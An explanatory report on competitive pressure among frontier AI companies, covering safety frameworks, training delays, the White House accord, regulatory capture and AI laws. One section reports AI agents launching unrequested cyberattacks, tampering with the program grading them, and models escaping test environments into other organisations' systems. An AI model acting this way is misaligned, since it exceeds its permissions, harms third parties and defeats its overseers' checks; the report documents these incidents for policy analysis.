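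It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model that was not one of the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models' percentages are therefore poor evidence of how an AI system would behave if it ran a company. Pham and colleagues also sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns, and people used all of them, while most models relied on a few. This may be the result most relevant to real races, because rival companies that took advice from the same model might all speed up or slow down together.

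### How frontier AI compares

Competition made products safer, or at least no more dangerous, when buyers could see the hazard and were its main victims, when accidents were small and frequent enough to learn from, and when the company could pay for the damage. Few industries meet every condition. Airline passengers, for example, couldn't see the hazards, and regulators made up for that. Frontier AI meets the conditions fairly well for everyday faults, such as wrong answers or an agent that deletes a customer's files, but badly for catastrophes.

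| Condition | Everyday faults | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can see the hazard | Partly. They can test a model on their own work but may miss subtle errors. | No. Even specialists have no reliable test. |
| The victims are the buyers | Mostly | No. Most victims would have had no say. |
| Accidents are small and frequent enough to learn from | Yes | No. The first one could be the last. |
| The company can pay | Usually | No |

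Many harms have features from both columns. AI-written fraud, for example, mostly hurts outsiders, but it is frequent, and the damage from a single case is small enough for a company to pay. Liability and ordinary regulation could therefore work if investigators can trace the fraud to a model. Car ratings suggest that publishing a safety score won't help outsiders much unless the score counts harm to them.

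Studying near misses offers the best hope of learning about catastrophe before one happens. In Rose's data from the 1980s, large airlines had about three accidents and reported 87 lesser incidents per million flights, which gave investigators nearly 30 warnings for every accident. AI companies could report comparable events, such as a model trying to get around its restrictions during a test. But Rose warns that the most careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents and so look less safe than they are. An AI company that reported every near miss while its rivals didn't would have the same problem, so companies are unlikely to report fully unless a rule requires all of them to.

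## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

AI companies had near misses in 2026 and reported at least some of them. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both rewritten their safety promises to allow for what rivals might do. Later that year, both delayed work on their most capable models. Competition clearly affects their decisions, but how much is hard to judge because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

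### Promises that depend on rivals

In a safety framework, a frontier company sets out which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. The company writes the framework itself and can change it.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The clause comes close to describing a race to the bottom. The conditions would limit how far OpenAI could lower its requirements in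 response to a rival, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a clause from its safety policy that had required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outran its safety controls, Firstpost reports. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic blames a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

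This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety promise, because Anthropic itself cited competition as the reason and its reputation suffered. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even when it was tempted to break them. Anthropic also acknowledged that what it feared, a rival overtaking it during a pause, had not yet happened when it gave up the promise.

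Besides competition, Anthropic said it changed its policy because specific lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid. The new policy also requires more disclosure than the old one, including regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. Outside experts will review some of these reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, but thought it better to break them openly than silently.

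Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional ones. They apply to models that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
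| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second promise resembles the version of the worked game in which each company does best by copying the other. This is a reasonable strategy, but a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from the promise. The first promise may also rarely apply, because Amodei says American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its managers at the time.

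### Faster releases and a warning from employees

The companies have also been working faster. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, after its stay inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

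Frequent releases are only weak evidence of carelessness. A company might release four models in about five weeks because its research is going well, or because it releases each improvement separately. But the pace leaves outsiders less time to study one model before the next arrives.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI that automates AI research could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration," and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together.

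The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the number of signatories soon reached 1,224 and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

The signatories know the pressure firsthand, and their request is what we would expect from companies in the hockey players' position. But "we can't stop because the others won't" is also a comfortable belief for people who are paid to continue, and several of the signatories help decide how fast their companies go. Signing required little of them, because the statement asked for the ability to slow down later and didn't commit anyone to slowing down now.

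### Agents that left their tests

The danger became less hypothetical during the summer, when a large group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. This became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models for people to download. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and how the agents tried to break into the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

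Other companies had similar, less severe problems. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed that a model had reached beyond its environment during a test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

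At least three AI companies have failed to keep their models inside a test environment, which suggests that carelessness is not limited to one firm. A company in less of a hurry might have built more secure test environments, but a careful company can also fail to foresee a new kind of behaviour, and nobody has shown that competitive pressure caused any of these incidents. All three companies disclosed what had happened, which gave their rivals a chance to learn from it.

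### September's agreement to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He worried that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

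He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He wrote that current models are a "gold mine" for such research, so even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's model depends on the same assumption.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
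2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed the same day that the industry needed to slow down and said his company would let evaluators in too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

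President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Companies might also have worried that a joint slowdown would break antitrust law, but Altman said OpenAI could address safety without waiting for an exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

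1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also lacks a common auditor and a single testing method. Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), but set no date for doing so.

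Outside auditors could still help companies slow down together, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals would have to learn what the auditors found. Under the accord, the auditors report to each company's own board.

### November's delay

Amodei (2026) published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. Anthropic had already postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect it better against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he wanted Congress to pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a rule that safety must keep up with capability.

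Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety research. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every four months and cannot start work on the next one until the wait ends. A 14-day wait would reduce its output from about three models a year to 2.7, and a 60- to 90-day wait would reduce it to between 1.7 and two. The true slowdown would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

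OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new level of capability. They said OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work, at a "real competitive cost". They also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its progress on perplexity, despite the commercial sensitivity.

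Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that typically gives the correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Publishing these scores is a form of openness that could help companies slow down together. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist considers perplexity hard to compare between companies, and that it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people leaves open where the first limit should be, who would verify it and what would happen to a company that broke it.

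### What restraint cost

Anyone can sign a statement, so the best evidence of restraint is what a company gave up.

| Act in 2026 | Likely cost | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its Mythos model from general release, February to June | Sales and part of its lead | That most customers could not use it |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | A "real competitive cost", of unknown size | Very little |
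| Anthropic delays training, November to January | Up to six weeks, or more if it extends the delay | That it disclosed a delay to investors, but not the dates |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | Small | What each company chooses to publish |

The Mythos case may be the one in which a company gave up the most. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that met its security requirements. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, according to EM360Tech. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

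A company that delays a release can still use the model internally to build the next one. The delay therefore protects the public from misuse, but does much less to reduce the risk of losing control of more advanced AI. Delays in training matter more for that risk.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how a training delay affects a lab's commercial prospects. If one of three equal labs falls six weeks behind, its chance of winning the commercial prize drops from 33% to about 31%. If it falls four months behind, the chance drops to about 27%. A six-week delay is therefore a real but modest sacrifice. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research in the meantime, so it is giving up less than the full six weeks.

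Tech Trenches is more sceptical, and points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing commercial products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November. These releases don't contradict the essay, in which Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, but they show how much a company can do while it is officially slowing down.

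Anthropic has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman said OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a push to improve security. These steps also protect the companies' most valuable property from theft, so the companies might have taken some of them anyway.

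The promise about evaluators has proved harder to keep. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, because there are company secrets to protect. Anthropic's deletions from METR's report are consistent with this.

### Motives on the stock market

Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest listing on record. The second essay came 11 days later. Cynics saw it as the company advertising how powerful and responsible it was. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced many funds to buy them.

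Investors may also have known about the delay already. Tech Trenches found it in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which the company said it had recently put off training a new model "for more than a month". Anthropic listed this among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. A company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus, so the filing is better evidence of the delay than anything in the essay. It also means that Amodei was announcing a decision his company had made at least five weeks earlier.

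A stock market listing can make a company hurry or make it more cautious. Shareholders who paid a high price want fast growth, and a company that reports its results regularly may find a long pause hard to defend. But a listed company worth a great deal has more to lose from a disaster, as a bank with a valuable charter does, and with $81 billion in new money, it doesn't have to rush out a product to survive. OpenAI put off its own listing, saying that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. If that was the real reason, the delay was another costly act, but a company can have several reasons to postpone a listing and announce only the one that makes it look best.

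### A bid to shut out rivals?

Some critics think the calls for caution are themselves a competitive move. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that only the largest companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they would write the rules and then shut out competitors. The Chinese newspaper Global Times similarly accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly.

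Companies do sometimes use regulation this way, and testing that costs every developer the same amount would burden small developers most. Amodei also wants to keep the restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's rivals whether or not they made anyone safer.

Other parts of Amodei's proposal would be odd choices for a company that only wanted protection. A waiting period for the most advanced models would affect the leading companies first and give those behind them time to catch up. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter rules than the federal government, and that obeying the new law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits.

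OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law fits the critics' theory better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal gave far more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on how anyone would measure the danger or choose the assessors. A selfish motive does not settle whether a rule is a good idea, because a rule can help both a company and the public, as the limits on CFCs that DuPont supported did.

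### Without the rivals

Nobody can observe how these companies would behave without competitors. Anthropic might have kept its promise to pause, or it might have found another reason to drop a commitment that had become expensive. It is easier for a company to blame rivals for such a decision than to admit that it wanted the revenue.

The restraint is just as hard to explain. Amodei thinks competition deserves some of the credit, and calls this a "race to the top." He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Anthropic promised on the same day to admit evaluators, and OpenAI's promise is a good example of a rival copying a safety practice. But the promises came during a week of public and congressional outrage, after an Anthropic researcher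 resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. Companies that expect regulation have a reason to act before it arrives, and if that is why these companies acted, political pressure deserves more of the credit than the market.

Two rivals also kept to their own release schedules. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in the same month that OpenAI paused its most capable models, and Google launched Gemini 4 that autumn, although Hassabis had supported Amodei's call. In September, a Google executive said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

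According to Alberto, OpenAI and Anthropic were far enough ahead in September that others would struggle to catch them. A company with that kind of lead can delay a few weeks and stay ahead, so their delays are weak evidence of what either company would do if it were behind.

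## Whether democratic governments act in time and in the public interest

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits that would also bind their rivals. Only governments can impose such limits, and two common concerns are that they will act too late or that they will serve an industry instead of the public.

### Seventy years of leaded petrol

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with regulating new technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

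Leaded petrol shows how long the delay can last. Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in Ohio in 1923. In 1924, five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it, in cars that could run on nothing else, before the government noticed.

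A government committee examined 252 men, many of whom worked around cars, and in January 1926 found no good grounds for a ban on leaded petrol. It recommended more research, but for about 40 years an industry-funded laboratory did most of that research. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The government ordered the first cuts in 1973 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, 71 years after Henderson's warning. The European Union banned it in 2000, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

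Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. The UN Environment Programme cites an estimate that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

This case is worse than Collingridge's theory would suggest, because an expert described the danger while it was still easy to avoid. The committee wanted proof of harm, and hardly anyone except the industry was funding research into it. Lead also ruins catalytic converters, so by the 1970s carmakers had a commercial reason to want unleaded petrol, much as DuPont had a reason to support limits on CFCs. Still, the last countries to give up leaded petrol included North Korea, Afghanistan, Iraq and Yemen, which were undemocratic but also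 poor or at war. Their record is hardly evidence that other kinds of government act faster than democracies.

Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma as one reason Anthropic supported only transparency laws at first. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify compulsory testing, and that governments are at least a year behind.

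Some kinds of AI are much easier to withdraw than others. A company can switch off a model within hours if it runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. A hospital that has replaced its clerks with AI also cannot quickly go back to working without it.

### Whose wishes policy follows

Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, can make a government's action useless or harmful even when it comes in time. The economist George Stigler explained in 1971 why this should be common. Suppose a rule raises prices by $1 a year for each of 300 million people and the money goes to ten firms. Each firm gains $30 million a year and can afford lobbyists, while a voter who loses $1 has little reason to fight the rule. Stigler thought firms would use this advantage to get subsidies, keep out new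 competitors, suppress substitute products and fix prices. In the 1930s, for example, American states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and railways had less to lose from competition with trucks.

Organised industries do sometimes lose. Most large airlines opposed the 1978 law that ended government control of fares, and Congress passed it anyway.

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested a broader version of the worry in 2014. They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in American policy between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the views of people with median incomes, those of people at the 90th percentile, and the positions of major interest groups. When they considered all three together, the views of the affluent and of interest groups predicted policy,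 while those of the median group had almost no effect. The government adopted about 45% of the changes that four fifths of affluent people supported, compared with 18% of those that only one fifth supported.

Critics have narrowed this result considerably. People at the 90th income percentile are mostly well-paid professionals, not billionaires. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the method could miss the influence of middle-income people because their views are so similar to those of the affluent. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%.

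Gilens and Page can reply that people don't have much power if they get what they want only when richer people agree. But the more worrying finding for AI may be that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. American institutions make change difficult, so when a technology moves quickly, companies often decide the result.

### Laws on frontier AI

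Lawmakers moved much faster on AI than on lead. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. It was weaker than a bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires frontier companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

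New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and signed a final, amended version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The original bill would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The final law instead relies on disclosure and caps the first fine at $1 million. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine for any of them would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

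The law still gives the state information it would not otherwise have. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter because the developers' best models are often unreleased.

The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, about a year and a half after it passed. In 18 months, METR's time horizon would grow about sixfold at its older rate and 32-fold at its recent one. A law that requires companies to report on whatever they have built can remain useful after such a change more easily than one that lists particular dangers.

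The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but the EU has postponed a large part of it. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, education and policing, were due to take effect in August 2026. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that they will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into other products. The Commission explained that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The same article mentions reports of lobbying by American and European technology firms and pressure from Washington.

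Both explanations are probably true. A lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it* said the original deadline had been practically impossible to meet. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and that the delay gave the EU more time but did not fix this.

The delay did not cover the rules for general-purpose models, the rules most relevant to catastrophe. The EU's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $900 million for a company with $30 billion in sales, and can require the developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

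In early December 2026, the main rules stand as follows.

| Rule | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Similar, but report within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts at the beginning of 2027 | Similar, with independent audits |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Disclosure for all, plus safety testing and incident reports for the most powerful |
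| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Risk management and human oversight |
| Federal review before release | Voluntary | Give the government up to 30 days' early access |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside audits and a board committee |

None of the American laws in the table lets a regulator stop a company from releasing a model that fails a safety test. After a meeting on 3 December, however, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first review by their boards' committees by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

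The federal government is also poorly equipped to judge what the auditors find. Its AI testing centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### Washington against the states

Technology companies want a single set of national AI rules, and the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on such laws by 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money.

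An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed a law that would, but pressure from Washington can still influence state legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the suits against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

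The companies have a reasonable complaint about the cost of following different rules in every state. Their trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. New York and California already have different deadlines for reporting the same incident. A national law could also cover developers that no state has the staff to supervise.

However, a national law that overrides state laws but requires little itself would leave companies with fewer rules than they have now. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia objects to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally barred states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now wants it to set a minimum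 that states could exceed. That change would protect states that act early but would not give companies the single set of rules they want.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The federal government acted on frontier models in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how well AI could find security flaws. An order was ready in late May, and the White House had invited company leaders to the signing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing after an overnight campaign by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June. According to *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (Geo News, 2026), the government had originally wanted up to 90 days with each model before release, companies had asked for 14, and the final figure was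 30.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to let the government examine those models before release. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that this is its main flaw, because a voluntary system cannot bind the developer who most needs it.

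Ten days later, the government used a different law to do what the order did not allow. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. The Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

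The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies in June, apparently at the government's request.

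A democratic government can therefore act on a dangerous model within hours, but it is much less clear that it should have acted in this case. Anthropic said that other public models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. A White House official said the controls were a last resort after the company refused to cooperate. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were in court over the label. Because the government has published no criteria, nobody outside it can tell whether it was protecting the public or punishing a company it disliked.

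The voluntary review is just as hard to judge. The administration finalised the review's rules in August but has not published them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the autumn it refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the public does not know which models the framework covers.

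Officials with wide discretion can keep up with AI, but voters and courts cannot easily check what they do. A law with criteria published in advance leaves less room for favouritism but takes longer to pass. Amodei's proposal tries to combine speed and accountability by letting the government block a model only for four specified risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

### Does licensing favour large firms?

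In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, and said that the state laws it encouraged were hurting start-ups. His argument follows Stigler's theory. Suppose a licence requires tests that cost $5 million per model. To license one model, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of that revenue, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The requirement would therefore protect established companies from most of their future competitors.

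California and New York deal with this problem by exempting small firms from the heaviest duties. Their laws cover only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. A start-up that uses someone else's model is not a frontier developer under these laws. If a company has spent $100 million on computing power to train a model, a $5 million test would add 5% to that cost and is unlikely to keep the company out of the market.

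A dangerous model may become cheap enough to train that it falls below the thresholds. Legislators would then have to choose between leaving it unregulated and regulating much smaller companies. In that case, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

The case against secret review is already strong. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen the federal framework while open-source developers were mostly left out. In June, the International Center for Law & Economics warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* that classified tests could favour established firms. A company without contacts in Washington can still prepare for a published standard.

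Industries can also capture a government by persuading it to do nothing. Anthropic might gain from rules that are expensive for smaller rivals to follow, but investors in other AI companies, who were also lobbying, might gain from having no rules.

### Money against votes in November 2026

Groups on both sides of the debate over regulation spent heavily on the congressional elections of 3 November. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, supported candidates who wanted stricter regulation. NDTV Profit reports that the group spent more than $63 million and that ten of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future, whose donors include Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light national rules. It spent at least $54 million. At the time of the report, 41 of its 48 candidates had won and two races were undecided.

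These success rates, 59% and 85%, are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. If 40 of the 48 had been certain to win, for example, 41 victories would mean it won only one of the eight races in doubt. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Supporting a sure winner can still buy access, but it does not change who sits in Congress. Public First's wins are also hard to interpret because Democrats won majorities in both houses that year.

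The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), so the result was not a rejection of regulation by voters. It might still frighten legislators who don't want to face similar spending.

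But attacking Bores also provoked a backlash. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent over $4 million on a Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won in a heavily Republican state. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, both won seats in the House.

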